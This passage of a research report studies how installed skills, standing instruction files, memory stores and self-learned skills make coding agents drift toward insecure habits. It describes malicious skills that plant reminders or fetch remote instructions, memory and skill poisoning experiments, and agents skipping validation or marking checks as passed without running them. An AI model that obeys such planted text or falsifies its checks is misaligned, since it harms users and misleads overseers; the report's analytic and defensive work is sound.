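Only the last two rows differ measurably from no guidance. The general principles covered most of the flaws but were too abstract to make the agents add the necessary checks. Guo and colleagues then built a library of more specific principles and revised it using each agent's own failures. The agent received an index and opened documents when they seemed relevant, much as it would with a skill. On new problems, the share of working code that was secure rose from 79.7–81.9%, depending on the agent, to 97.1–98.5%. Installed text can therefore lower vulnerability rates a great deal. If harmful text follows the same pattern, a concrete example that turns off the certificate check should do more damage than a vague preference for short code.

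Guidance meant to make code more secure can also make it work less well. An agent did worse with an early library that Guo and colleagues had a model write than with no guidance, because the library led it to reject valid input. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found that security guidance slightly increased the number of secure solutions but reduced the number that worked. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four agents worked with and without the same 278-word rules file. Automated checkers flagged 31 places in their code, all of them false alarms, so the experiment found no confirmed change in security. But one agent's score on hidden tests of whether the code worked fell from 99.0% to 67.7% with the file present.

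*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) isolates the effect of such a file. Claude Code and OpenCode, another coding agent, work on the same repository tasks with either no project file or one of two versions of CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and nothing else changes. For tasks prone to out-of-bounds reads, the files describe the code as internal high-performance infrastructure and ask for a concise implementation consistent with adjacent code. None of this sounds like an attack, and the last request closely resembles the instruction that widened the gap at ETH Zurich.

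### A toy model of accumulation

Sun and colleagues suggest that each copied flaw could become a template for more, but they studied one programming task at a time and did not follow a repository through that cycle. A toy model, made for this report, illustrates what the cycle could do.

Let N be the number of places in the code where a practice matters, such as every place that opens a connection, and let s be the share of them that are insecure. The agent adds one place at a time, and each new one is insecure with probability a + b·s. The constant a is the rate when no existing code is insecure, and b measures how strongly existing flaws raise it. The number of insecure places is sN, so

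d(sN)/dN = a + b·s

The left side equals s + N·ds/dN. Since N·ds/dN is the same as ds/d(ln N), this gives

ds/d(ln N) = a − (1 − b)·s

Because of the logarithm, the change in s depends on proportional growth in the number of places, so going from 1,000 places to 2,000 has the same effect as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

As long as b is below 1, the share of flaws levels off at a/(1 − b). If b is 0.35, close to the C/C++ gap, and a is 0.05, an invented value, the share settles at 7.7%, compared with 5% if the agent never copied. Copying therefore multiplies the final share by a fixed factor, here about 1.5.

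Now suppose that a user installs a skill that raises a to 0.15 when the code has 1,000 such places, and removes it at 2,000. With the skill installed, the share heads towards 23.1%, following

s(N) = 0.231 − 0.154 · (N/1,000)^(−0.65)

and reaches about 13.3% at 2,000 places. That is about 265 insecure places, where there would have been about 154 without the skill. The skill's direct influence accounts for 100 of the extra ones, and copying for the rest.

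After the skill is removed, the agent's behaviour recovers faster than the code. The chance that a new place is insecure was 7.7% before the skill, 17.7% just after installation and 19.6% just before removal. Removal lowers it to 9.6%, about 2 points above where it started. But 13.3% of all existing places are still insecure, 5.6 points more than there would be without the skill. Unless someone repairs the insecure places, this excess shrinks only as new code dilutes the old, and it halves when the code reaches 2,000 · 2^(1/0.65), or about 5,800 places. By then the number of extra insecure places has risen from about 112 to about 162, because the agent has kept copying them.

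The table repeats the calculation for other values of b, with the share starting each time from its settled value.

| b | Settled share before the skill | Share at removal | Size at which the excess halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no copying) | 5.0% | 10.0% | 4,000 |
| 0.08 (near the backend gap) | 5.4% | 10.6% | 4,200 |
| 0.35 (near the average C/C++ gap) | 7.7% | 13.3% | 5,800 |
| 0.55 (largest gap when told to follow style) | 11.1% | 17.1% | 9,300 |

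Even without copying, the code has to double in size before the excess halves, because the old flaws are still in it. Copying makes a large difference only if b is near the C/C++ figures, and nobody knows where ordinary code falls in this range.

The model also assumes that the risk rises linearly with s. The ETH Zurich experiments compared mostly secure with mostly insecure surrounding code, so they provide little evidence about the values in between. If agents instead follow whichever pattern is more common, flaws would hardly spread while they were rare but could spread quickly once they were in the majority. An agent also looks for the most similar code rather than an average sample of the repository, so flaws could be dense around the tasks for which the skill loaded and rare elsewhere.

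The model holds a and b constant, apart from the skill's effect on a. A better language model might lower either one, and a skill with an instruction to match existing code would raise b. The model also assumes that nobody rejects, deletes or repairs anything, and any of these would lower the share. Guo and colleagues cite a finding that 58.2% of agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in popular GitHub repositories received no explicit review, which makes this assumption more plausible. Finally, the model treats the places as separate. If they all call one shared function that switches off the certificate check, they are all insecure, and correcting that function repairs them all.

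## How a skill's influence enters memory, standing instructions and learned skills

In the example of the disabled certificate check, the insecure practice spread because the agent read code it had written earlier. The skill might also add a line about internal services to a standing instruction file, or the agent might store a note on how it connected to the billing service. A self-evolving skill system, which turns records of past runs into new or revised skills, might write the practice into one of those skills. Any of these could lead the agent to repeat the practice in a repository that has no insecure code to copy.

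Security researchers have found published skills that edit standing instruction files, but they did not measure how agents behaved afterwards. Laboratory measurements exist for memory and learned skills, but the four experiments described below began with a document, a tool result or records of past runs, not an installed skill.

### Additions to standing instruction files

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes an OpenClaw skill called devinism, whose author presents it as "the first AI religion" and a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread between agents. Users who follow its documentation run an installer that copies the skill into the local skills folder and writes reminders into two standing instruction files, SOUL.md and AGENTS.md.

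The reminders are then present even in sessions about unrelated work. Deleting the skill's folder may leave them in place, so the skill could keep influencing the agent after the user removes it. The case shows that someone published a skill that works this way, but VirusTotal does not report how many agents devinism reached or whether the reminders changed their behaviour.

Another skill in the same analysis, called wake-up, installs a file named HEARTBEAT.md and tells the agent to process it every four hours. The agent then contacts the skill author's server, uploads data and checks for new instructions. Whoever runs the server can change what the agent reads without publishing a new version of the skill, so pinning the skill to one version, as OWASP recommends, would not keep its influence constant. VirusTotal thinks the skill may be an art project or a social experiment.

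Skills like these seem to be a small minority of the known malicious ones. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public registries, 81% of them published by two accounts. In 86.3% of the skills, the attack was a fake prerequisite that the agent was supposed to install. A few instead attacked the agent's identity, the priority order of its instructions, or the way its sessions start and end. A skill can interfere with the start of a session by registering a hook, a command that the agent's software runs automatically at a set point. The hook then runs in every later session, whether or not the model loads the skill again.

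The collection provides little evidence about ordinary skills. Guo and colleagues started from public reports of malicious skills, searched for related ones, and kept only those that two reviewers judged to be malicious. They would have excluded a well-meant skill that adds a bad instruction to AGENTS.md.

Guo and colleagues also had a model write new malicious skills and ran each one in an isolated environment. Skills whose text told the agent to do something concrete, such as open a file, passed verification 88.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for skills whose text tried to change the agent's role, goals or answers. The second figure overstates how often such text worked, because a skill also passed if the agent noticed the manipulation and refused. Each test was a single short run, so the tests did not measure whether a new identity would have lasted.

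Legitimate skills may also edit these files. A skill for setting up projects, for example, might add a line to AGENTS.md telling agents to follow the existing style. In the ETH Zurich experiments, that instruction widened the gap between agents working near secure code and agents working near insecure code. If AGENTS.md is in a shared repository, the line also reaches the agents of colleagues who never installed the skill.

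### Records that agents imitate

After finishing a task, many agents store the request and the steps taken, often only if the task succeeded. When a new request arrives, the agent's software searches these records for similar requests and puts the best matches into the context as examples, which the model tends to imitate. If the new task succeeds, the software stores its record too, and that record can serve as an example for later tasks.

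Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, studied this loop in DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. For a request q, the agent retrieves

Retr(q) = Retr_lex(q) ∪ Retr_vec(q)

The first set contains the three stored records that best match the request's wording, and the second contains the three closest to it in meaning. A record therefore has to rank highly on only one of the two searches. After a successful task, the store M grows by one record:

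M ← M ∪ {(q, R_q)}

where R_q is the account of how the agent handled q.

The attack began with a document made to look like ordinary project notes. It contained code that the agent ran while reading, which built a memory store of 110 records. A hundred described sound ways of cleaning, analysing and reporting data. The other ten recommended unsafe shortcuts labelled "validated" and "safe". One recommended treating every column as text to get past a check of a table's structure, then recording the check as passed. Another recommended filling missing values with zeros and marking the job as successful.

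Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. It retrieved 48 records, and 23 of them (47.9%) came from the planted ten. Random selection would have produced about four. The planted records were retrieved so often because the requests in them resembled common ones, such as how to check a file's structure quickly.

That figure measures what the agent read. Srivastava and He say the agent then adopted shortcuts such as skipping validation, but they do not report how often. They also wrote the 12 requests and all 110 records themselves, and the search might return fewer of the planted records from a store with thousands of real ones on the same topics. GPT-4o is now an old model, which hardly affects the retrieval figure because the search does not depend on the model's judgement, but a newer model might be more or less likely to imitate what it finds.

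A skill could start the same loop without directly changing the memory store. Suppose the skill includes an instruction to skip a slow validation step. The agent skips it, the task succeeds, and the software stores an accurate account of the run. On a later, similar task, the agent may find that account and skip the step even though the skill has not loaded.

This also limits one of the defences that Srivastava and He proposed but did not test, in which the agent would attach a cryptographic signature to every record of its own successful work and ignore records without one. The defence would exclude the planted records in their experiment, but it would accept the account in the previous paragraph because the agent wrote that account itself after a task that succeeded.

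### What happens after a memory is stored

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked planted text across later sessions and measured how agents behaved. The agents worked through sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each task started in a fresh context, and one of five memory systems carried information between tasks. During the first task, the researchers added an unwanted instruction to the result of one tool call and did not intervene again. In the paper's example, an email falsely says that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address.

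The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna on 93 sequences, each confined to one kind of work.

| Memory system | What it stores | Runs in which it stored the planted text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | facts linked to episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |
| Letta | layered memory | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
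| Mem0 | extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | a graph of relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

Text counts as stored here even if only a fragment or a paraphrase survived. The systems differed mostly at retrieval. Graphiti stored the text almost every time, but its searches return facts about relations and often left out the instruction.

Retrieval led to action in about a quarter of cases for four of the systems and in 14% for Mem0. The 47.9% in MemoryGraft could therefore correspond to a much lower rate of unsafe behaviour. But the two experiments planted different things, and an agent may resist an odd instruction about invoices and still copy a convenient shortcut from what looks like its own successful work.

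The planted text also spread to new memory entries. Yang and colleagues found that, depending on the system, between 18% and 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved at least some of it from entries that a later session had written or altered. The researchers kept retrieved memories out of the records of new sessions, so direct copying cannot explain this. The text re-entered memory through what the agents did and wrote in later tasks, or when the memory system reworked its own entries. This resembles copying between code sites, and it means that deleting the original entry of planted text may not remove all of it.

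In sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed all four kinds of work, agents acted on the planted text less often over time with every system except Letta, where the rate stayed near 15%. Letta's core memory supplies the same context from session to session, so text that gets into it works much like a line in a standing instruction file.

Earlier memories offered some protection. When the mixed sequences began with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the share of later tasks affected fell for every system, to between 0% (Letta) and 5.3% (Memora). Yang and colleagues attribute most of the change to competition, since the planted text had to outrank more memories in each search. An agent with an empty memory may therefore be easier to influence than one that has worked for its owner for months. However, a low rate per task can still affect many users. The actions behind Memora's 5.3%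 occurred in 45% of its runs.

These figures come from text not adapted to any particular memory system, though the paper is less clear about the mixed sequences. When Yang and colleagues had another model refine the text, the share of affected tasks in the one-domain sequences rose to between 9.3% and 46.3%. They did not test any defences.

### How repeated experience becomes a skill

A memory record influences an agent only when a search retrieves it, and then only as an example. If a self-evolving skill system turns the same experience into a skill, the agent receives it as an instruction. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests two such systems. SkillClaw gathers sessions from many users, and a language model compares them with the current skills and decides whether to revise a skill, create one or change nothing. Accepted changes go to all users,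 so a few people's habits can affect everyone's agents. Trace2Skill uses separate models to analyse successful and failed runs, then merges their lessons into a skill.

An unwanted habit ends up in the skill only if three conditions are met. The model that writes the skill must receive records that contain the habit. It must treat the habit as a general lesson instead of a detail of one task. The habit must also remain in the text after the summarising and merging that produce the final version.

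Each trial used 30 records of spreadsheet work, including three that the researchers had prepared so that an unwanted behaviour seemed to explain the outcome. In SkillClaw these three were successful runs in which the behaviour appeared to have helped, while in Trace2Skill they were failed runs in which its absence appeared to be the problem. The researchers then checked whether the behaviour had entered the skill's text.

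| Behaviour | SkillClaw | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data to an outside address | 137 of 150 | 101 of 150 |
| Deleting source files | 139 of 150 | 124 of 150 |
| Changing where packages come from | 124 of 150 | 116 of 150 |
| Switching off security checks | 146 of 150 | 28 of 150 |
| All trials | 546 of 600 (91.0%) | 369 of 600 (61.5%) |

The SkillClaw trials used six language models to write the skills. GPT-5.4 included the unwanted behaviour in 70 of 100 trials, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and the larger of two Qwen3.5 models did so every time.

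The instruction to switch off security checks had the highest rate in SkillClaw and by far the lowest in Trace2Skill. Chen and colleagues attribute this to what the model in each system looks for. In SkillClaw, it looks for what successful runs had in common, so it can wrongly treat a skipped check as part of the workflow. In Trace2Skill, it looks for what a failed run lacked, which is less likely to be identified as permission to skip a check. This focus on what was missing also made Trace2Skill fairly susceptible to the other three behaviours, which can look like fixes.

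These rates may overstate the risk. The behaviours in the records were harmless stand-ins, such as clearing one temporary test folder, and a model may accept those more readily than an instruction to delete a user's files. The researchers also did not turn on SkillClaw's two optional quality checks. They examined only the text of the finished skills and did not run an agent on them, so the 91.0% figure does not measure how often an agent would take harmful actions.

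Repetition greatly affected whether the behaviour entered the skill. With one prepared record among 30, it did so in 5 of 25 trials, with two in 21, and with three in all 25. When the pool grew to 100 records, three prepared records were still enough in 22 of 25 trials. It also mattered that the behaviour seemed to cause the outcome. When the researchers merely inserted it at one point in the record, it entered the skill in 8 of 25 trials.

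An installed skill would naturally supply such repetition. If the skill recommends a shortcut, the agent takes it in one matching task after another, and the successful runs all contain it. The learning system's records are then genuine and show a consistent pattern. The system may write the shortcut into a new skill with a different name, which remains after the user deletes the first one. None of the experiments here tested that whole sequence.

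### Learning too much from a correct run

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used only runs in which the agent had solved the task correctly. Each run contained a habit that was right for that task but wrong for others. In the programming tasks, the habit was to renumber the rows of a table before returning it, which is correct when the user wants new row numbers but loses information when the old labels are meaningful. In one of the language tasks, the habit was to accept that one sentence follows from another if its words appear there in sequence. For example, "The teacher who thanked the nurse left" contains the words "the nurse left" but does not imply that the nurse left.

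The attacker in this experiment could choose which 15 successful runs the system learned from and attach notes that attributed their success to the habit. The attacker could not alter the runs or edit the skill. The table compares the agent's accuracy when using a skill learned from ordinary successful runs with its accuracy when using one learned from the selected and annotated runs. The language model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. AutoSkill is another system that learns skills from experience.

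| Task | AutoSkill | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 94% → 24% | 92% → 13% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 80% → 58% | 79% → 4% |
| Write code for a data table | 54% → 44% | 54% → 36% |

The drops are steep partly because of the test questions. In the first task, the habit gives the wrong answer to every question, and for the other tests the researchers excluded types of problems unrelated to the habit. The loss would be smaller across a normal mix of work.

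Zhang and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts the tasks that the agent solved with the ordinary skill and then got wrong in a way that showed the habit. The paper's headline figure of 95.71% is the highest of 18 results, which cover three language models, two learning systems and three tasks. The lowest is 11.9% and the median is about 38%.

Much of the drop in accuracy came from the notes. Without them, accuracy under AutoSkill returned to 96% on the first task and 90% on the second, so the successful runs alone did not teach the bad habit there. Ordinary run records contain no notes written to promote a habit, which makes accidental drift of this kind less likely than the main results suggest. On the programming task, however, removing the notes raised accuracy only from 44% to 45%, still well below the 54% of the ordinary skill. The choice of runs may have been enough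 to do harm there, though a difference of this size on one test is weak evidence.

How easily these systems absorb a habit remains disputed. Zhang and colleagues tried the method of Chen and colleagues in a pilot with nine attempts on Trace2Skill and nine on AutoSkill. None produced a skill with the complete behaviour, and Trace2Skill rejected all nine attempts made on it. Chen and colleagues had reported success in 61.5% of their Trace2Skill trials. The two groups used different behaviours and different criteria for success, and 18 attempts is a small sample. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat either group's rates as a property of the learning systems in general.

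### Why success is a poor filter

Learning systems often keep only successful runs, on the reasonable assumption that an agent should repeat what worked. This filter removes bad habits that make the task fail before anyone judges the result. It misses the disabled certificate check because the tests still pass and the software records the run as a success. If an attacker exploits the missing check a year later, no one goes back to correct the record.

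To see what such a filter does to a shortcut, let x be the share of runs that take it. Let p_1 be the success rate of runs with the shortcut and p_0 the success rate of runs without it. Among the runs that the filter keeps, the share with the shortcut is

x′ = x·p_1 / [x·p_1 + (1 − x)·p_0]

If the shortcut makes no difference to success, p_1 equals p_0 and the filter leaves the shortcut's share unchanged. If the shortcut often causes visible failures, its share falls, as intended.

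Keeping only successful runs in memory can teach an agent to skip safety steps, because some of those steps exist to stop a task. Suppose that 20% of runs skip a validation step (all the figures here are invented). Runs that include the step succeed 80% of the time, since it sometimes finds bad data and halts the job. Runs that skip it succeed 95% of the time, because bad data goes unnoticed. Among the successful runs, the share that skipped validation is 0.19/0.83, or about 23%. If the agent then skips validation at that rate and the cycle repeats, the share reaches 58% after ten rounds. Real agents would probably change more slowly, as they do not imitate every record they retrieve, but they would still drift towards skipping validation without anyone asking them to.

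A shortcut can also make the record of success unreliable. Several of the planted records in MemoryGraft contained advice to mark a check as passed without running it. A filter that relies on that mark would accept every such run.

SkillPoison exposes a different weakness, which lies in how the learning system draws lessons from correct runs. Even a perfect judge of success would have kept these runs, but the learning system then wrongly turned actions that were right for particular tasks into general instructions. Judging each run separately cannot prevent this, because whether a lesson is too broad depends on the tasks to which the agent will later apply it.

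Testing the finished skill for usefulness may not reveal that it is compromised either. On 100 spreadsheet tasks, an agent with one of the compromised skills from the experiment by Chen and colleagues fully solved 20%, while an agent without a skill fully solved 18%. The difference could easily be chance, but the score gave no reason to withdraw the skill.

### Checking who supports a lesson

These experiments tested only one defence, which checks where the evidence for a lesson comes from. Chen and colleagues built a pilot gate that lets a new lesson into a skill only if at least three users and three separate groups of records support it. The gate also rejects lessons that owe most of their support to a single source, and it counts closely similar wording against a lesson. It blocked all 25 compromised skill updates in the test and accepted the only legitimate lesson, which was backed by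 five varied sessions. With just one legitimate lesson tested, it is unknown how often the gate would block good ones. The test also took the grouping of the records as given. Chen and colleagues add that an attacker with several accounts could imitate variety.

A popular skill could get past such a gate with no attacker involved. If thousands of people install a skill that skips validation, their agents will all produce successful runs that skip it. The records will come from different users, companies and tasks, and their wording will vary. They will count as excellent support under the gate's criteria, even though they all trace back to one file.

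Chen and colleagues raise a related problem with skills that a learning system has written itself. Once such a skill guides other agents, their runs repeat its advice and seem to confirm it. Chen and colleagues did not measure this effect because their experiments stopped after one round of learning. They suggest keeping a history that links each version of a skill to the records behind it, and testing agents without the skill to see whether they would have behaved the same way anyway.

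## Measuring drift by running the agent with and without the skill

Running an agent without a skill is the most direct way to learn whether the skill changed its behaviour. In a paired run, the same agent attempts the same task twice from the same starting files, with the skill available in only one attempt. A single pair is weak evidence because an agent's behaviour varies from one run to the next. Over many pairs, the difference in how often a behaviour occurs with and without the skill estimates the skill's direct effect.

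In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 3,920 such pairs. They wrote ten tasks for each of 98 public programming skills, and four combinations of agent and model attempted every task once with the skill and once without. One skill explained how to load a program's settings with a library called Viper. Agents used Viper in all 40 runs with this skill and in 20 of the 40 without it, a direct effect of 50 percentage points. The tasks called for what the skill taught, so the effect on everyday requests could be smaller.

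The result depends on how the skill reaches the agent. Han and colleagues ordered the agent to load the skill, but in ordinary use the agent decides whether to load it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Skill Evolution* that a rule newly added to a skill had only about half as much effect on four agents' actions when the agents could make that decision. Drift, as defined earlier, depends on whether the skill is available, so runs in which the agent never opens it count too.

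The run without the skill also needs checking. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalysed results from another benchmark, SkillsBench, and reports that one agent program had listed 48 built-in skills in four of six prompts that were supposed to contain no skills.

Extra text might also change an agent's behaviour regardless of its content. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) therefore recommends a third condition with inert text of the same length, and SkillShift included one. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), agents passed 67.5% of tasks with a data-science skill and 66.9% with equally long guidance on office supplies.

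Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a tighter comparison in *Skill or Skip?* When a run reached a point where the agent might load a skill, they continued it as two copies, forcing one to load the skill and the other to skip it. The copies share the same history up to the split, so a difference between them can come only from the skill or from chance after that point.

### Why task success is a poor measure

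Most studies of skills compare pass rates, the share of tasks on which the agent's work passes a set of tests. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) is typical. It uses three runs per condition and measures the change in pass rate. But pass rates can miss drift, which often involves a choice between several solutions that all pass, as with the disabled certificate check.

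Pass rates also have a ceiling, and opposite effects can cancel out. Across all pairs in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, the average share of tests passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%, even though the Viper skill changed the library in half its runs.

A pass rate can even rise for reasons other than better work. Zhang and Long found three tasks whose tests enforced a requirement that appeared only in the skill. One task asked for spreadsheet formulas, but its tests read only the stored results, and the skill told the agent to recalculate before saving. The average score on these three tasks rose from 5.0% to 79.6% with the skill.

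A finer score can reveal differences that a pass/fail score misses. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, broke each task into requirements and measured the share that the agent met. Among 879 pairs in which both runs failed, the share rose by more than 0.10 with the skill in 20.9% of pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. But this score still measures progress on the task, and a checklist drawn from the task's requirements would omit a security check that nobody requested.

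### Counterfactual Trace Auditing

In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared what agents did during the runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, attempted each of 49 software tasks from SWE-Skills-Bench once with the task's skill and once without.

The method first converts each run's log into a sequence of events, such as reading a file or running a command. Fixed rules then divide the sequence into phases: orientation, implementation, validation, debugging and finalisation. For example, orientation ends when the agent first writes something, and edits after a failed test count as debugging.

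Next, the method lines up the phases of the two runs in order. Within matching phases, it pairs steps for which the agent gave similarly worded reasons. It records a divergence when paired steps differ in the files involved, the content written or the outcome, or when an action occurs in only one run. A separate search finds files that only the agent with the skill wrote.

A final set of rules gives each divergence whichever of five labels apply. The counts below are calculated from the paper's averages per task.

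| Pattern | What the rules are meant to find | Times found |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural scaffolding | a step from the skill that the agent otherwise leaves out | 11 |
| Edge-case prompting | an added safeguard for a case the skill lists | 186 |
| Redundant exploration | more work that ends in much the same code | 42 |
| Surface anchoring | text copied from the skill that does not suit the project | 184 |
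| Concept bleed | additions that the task did not request | 99 |

There were 696 divergences and 522 labels in total, while the average pass rate changed by 0.3 points. The pass rate did not change on 45 of the 49 tasks. On 37 tasks, the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without the skill, so the pass rate had almost no room to rise. These 37 tasks accounted for 415 of the labels.

The pass rate fell on only one task, from 100% to 80%, and the method found none of its five patterns on that task. Zhou and colleagues think the agent stopped early because the skill's procedure ended with an instruction to commit and document the work. Without the skill, the agent kept testing. If this explanation, which is based on a single pair of runs, is right, the skill discouraged a safety habit without mentioning it, and none of the five patterns covers such an effect.

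### Literal copying and off-task additions

The templates in these skills can displace details of the user's request, though nothing suggests that the skills were meant to cause harm. In one task from *SWE-Skills-Bench*, the user asked for four workflow files in a folder called ci. The skill contained a template for such a file, but the template's first line placed it in a different folder. Without the skill, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 put the files where the user wanted them and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it used the template's location and failed 14 of them.

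Copying can also help. With a skill on defensive shell scripting, the agent copied the skill's standard script header almost word for word and passed 91% of tests, up from 73%. Zhou and colleagues class surface anchoring as destructive, but they counted ten cases of it in this run and acknowledge that some of the copied lines were correct error handling. The 184 cases are therefore better read as a count of copying than of damage.

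In 112 of the 696 divergences, the agent with the skill also wrote to files that the run without the skill never touched. Many were configuration files, documentation or test code that were not part of the task. One extra file may be harmless, but an extra configuration file could change how later programs are built or tested.

### How much identical runs differ

The main weakness of this audit is that Zhou and colleagues ran each task once per condition and never compared two runs without the skill. Some of the 696 divergences would have appeared between any two runs, and nobody knows how many. The labels are somewhat less affected by this problem, because several rules check for a match with the skill's text. But as few as three consecutive words or symbols can trigger the copying rule, and two pieces of code may share that many by accident. The researchers also did not compare the labels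 with human judgements.

Runs with the same setup can differ a lot. In *WatchPoint* (2026), one model attempted 980 tasks twice with its randomness setting at zero, and 113 of them (11.5%) passed in one run but failed in the other.

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) has the kind of control the audit lacks. It splits repeated runs of the same agent into two random halves and compares them on six measures, such as the number of actions. Any one measure appeared to differ in about 6% of comparisons, close to the 5% expected by chance, but at least one of the six appeared to differ in 30.5%. Someone who looks for many kinds of drift at once will probably find one by chance, so it helps to choose the behaviour beforehand.

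Chance may also explain some of what Han and colleagues observed. In 240 of their pairs, the two runs' scores differed by at least 50 points. The run with the skill did better in 122 of these and worse in 118. They also found that a skill's effect with one combination of agent and model hardly predicted its effect with another, and concluded that the effect depends on the combination. Noise alone would produce the same result. The evidence of a real effect is better for one skill on concurrent programming, which lowered scores by 16 to 19 points in all four combinations.

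Zhang and Long show that a few runs can easily mislead. They selected the cases in SkillsBench where a skill seemed to hurt, by 56.2 points on average. In runs they had held back, the average loss for those cases was 9.9 points. Some skills may still have done harm, but the first figure was several times too large. Anyone who finds apparent drift in a first comparison should repeat the comparison with new runs before trusting the size of the drift.

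### How many runs a small shift requires

Suppose a behaviour occurs at rate p_0 without the skill and p_1 with it. The approximate number of independent runs needed in each condition is

n = [z_a · √(2 · p̄ · (1 − p̄)) + z_b · √(p_0 · (1 − p_0) + p_1 · (1 − p_1))]² / (p_1 − p_0)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The value z_a = 1.96 belongs to a two-sided 5% test, which reports a difference in 5% of experiments when there is none. The value z_b = 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real shift of this size four times out of five.

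For a rise from 5% to 25%, the numerator is about 1.95 and the denominator is 0.20² = 0.04, so each condition needs 49 runs. For a rise from 5% to 8%, the numerator is about 0.953 and the denominator is 0.03² = 0.0009, so each condition needs 1,059 runs. The table also includes the three effects from the invented example at the start.

| Shift in rate | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 5% to 25% | 49 |
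| 5% to 15% (direct effect) | 141 |
| 5% to 11% (residue) | 320 |
| 15% to 22% (accumulated effect) | 482 |
| 5% to 8% | 1,059 |

A shift as large as the one towards polars in SkillShift would show up within about ten runs. Detecting the accumulated effect in the example takes more than three times as many runs as detecting the direct effect, so a test just large enough to detect a skill's direct effect will often miss the accumulated one.

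Existing benchmarks are small by this standard. According to Zhang and Long, three runs per condition with each of SkillsBench's 18 combinations of agent and model could reliably detect a loss on a single task only above about 24 points. Ten runs would lower that to about 13. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of a set of 500 programming tasks, in which detecting a two-point change in success took about nine runs of the whole set and a one-point change took about 36, because halving the change roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

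Using the same tasks in both conditions can reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) had 924 runs per condition, a success rate of about 24%, and a margin of error of 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points on differences between conditions. Independent runs would have given a margin of about 3.9 points, so using the same tasks presumably helped. Repeating a few tasks many times is less useful, since a skill may affect only those tasks.

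The measurement also depends on the choice of tasks. An agent can skip a certificate check only if the task involves a connection, so most runs on a general set of tasks would not test for this. Wang and colleagues wrote each request so that the rule under test applied. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the resulting rate is a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs in a normal week.

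### Following an agent over time

To track drift, an owner can have the agent repeat a fixed set of tasks at regular intervals. Each run should use a disposable copy of the agent's memory, standing instruction files and code. Otherwise the tests would leave notes and code behind and change the behaviour they are meant to measure.

With small samples, a slow rise is hard to see in any one week. A cumulative-sum chart, a method from factory quality control that dates from 1954, adds up small excesses over time. In the form given by *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), the running total after measurement i is

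U_i = max(0, U_(i−1) + X_i − μ_0 − K)

Here X_i is the new result, μ_0 is the expected result and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a run of good weeks does not hide later bad ones. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold H.

Suppose an owner runs 100 tasks a week and expects five insecure choices. To detect a rise to eight, the owner sets K to 1.5, half the difference, and H to 9. Each week, the owner subtracts 6.5 (the expected five plus K) from the count and adds the result to the total. In these invented results, the true rate rises to about 8% from week 5.

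| Week | Insecure choices | Count minus 6.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 7 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 9 | +2.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 8 | +1.5 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 10 | +3.5 | 9.5 (alarm) |

No single week stands out. The common rule of flagging results three standard deviations above the expected value would have required a count of 12. A higher H would reduce false alarms but delay detection of a real rise.

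The chart depends on an accurate baseline. If the owner had estimated it from a single week, they could easily have counted three or eight insecure choices by chance when the true average was five. With a baseline of eight, the chart above would never have raised an alarm. The weekly results may also vary more than the example assumes, since one new memory note could affect many tasks at once.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested such alarms on language models in long conversations, a different setting from installed skills. A cumulative-sum rule developed on one model detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with a second model and 1 of 18 with a third. In some conversations the decline began with the first turn, so there was no normal period to use as a baseline. An owner who starts measuring only after installing a skill similarly has no baseline from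 before the skill.

### Separating the skill from a model update

Over several months, the model behind an agent will probably change. If an alarm goes off after that, it won't be clear whether the skill, the accumulated state or the new model raised the rate. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) acknowledges that a change in the hosted model could account for part of the difference between its runs with and without skills, because some of the runs without skills took place earlier.

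The remedy is to test the old and new models, each with and without the skill, on identical copies of the persistent state. The table shows two hypothetical updates.

| Model | Without skill | With skill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| New model, first case | 9% | 19% | 10 points |
| New model, second case | 2% | 15% | 13 points |

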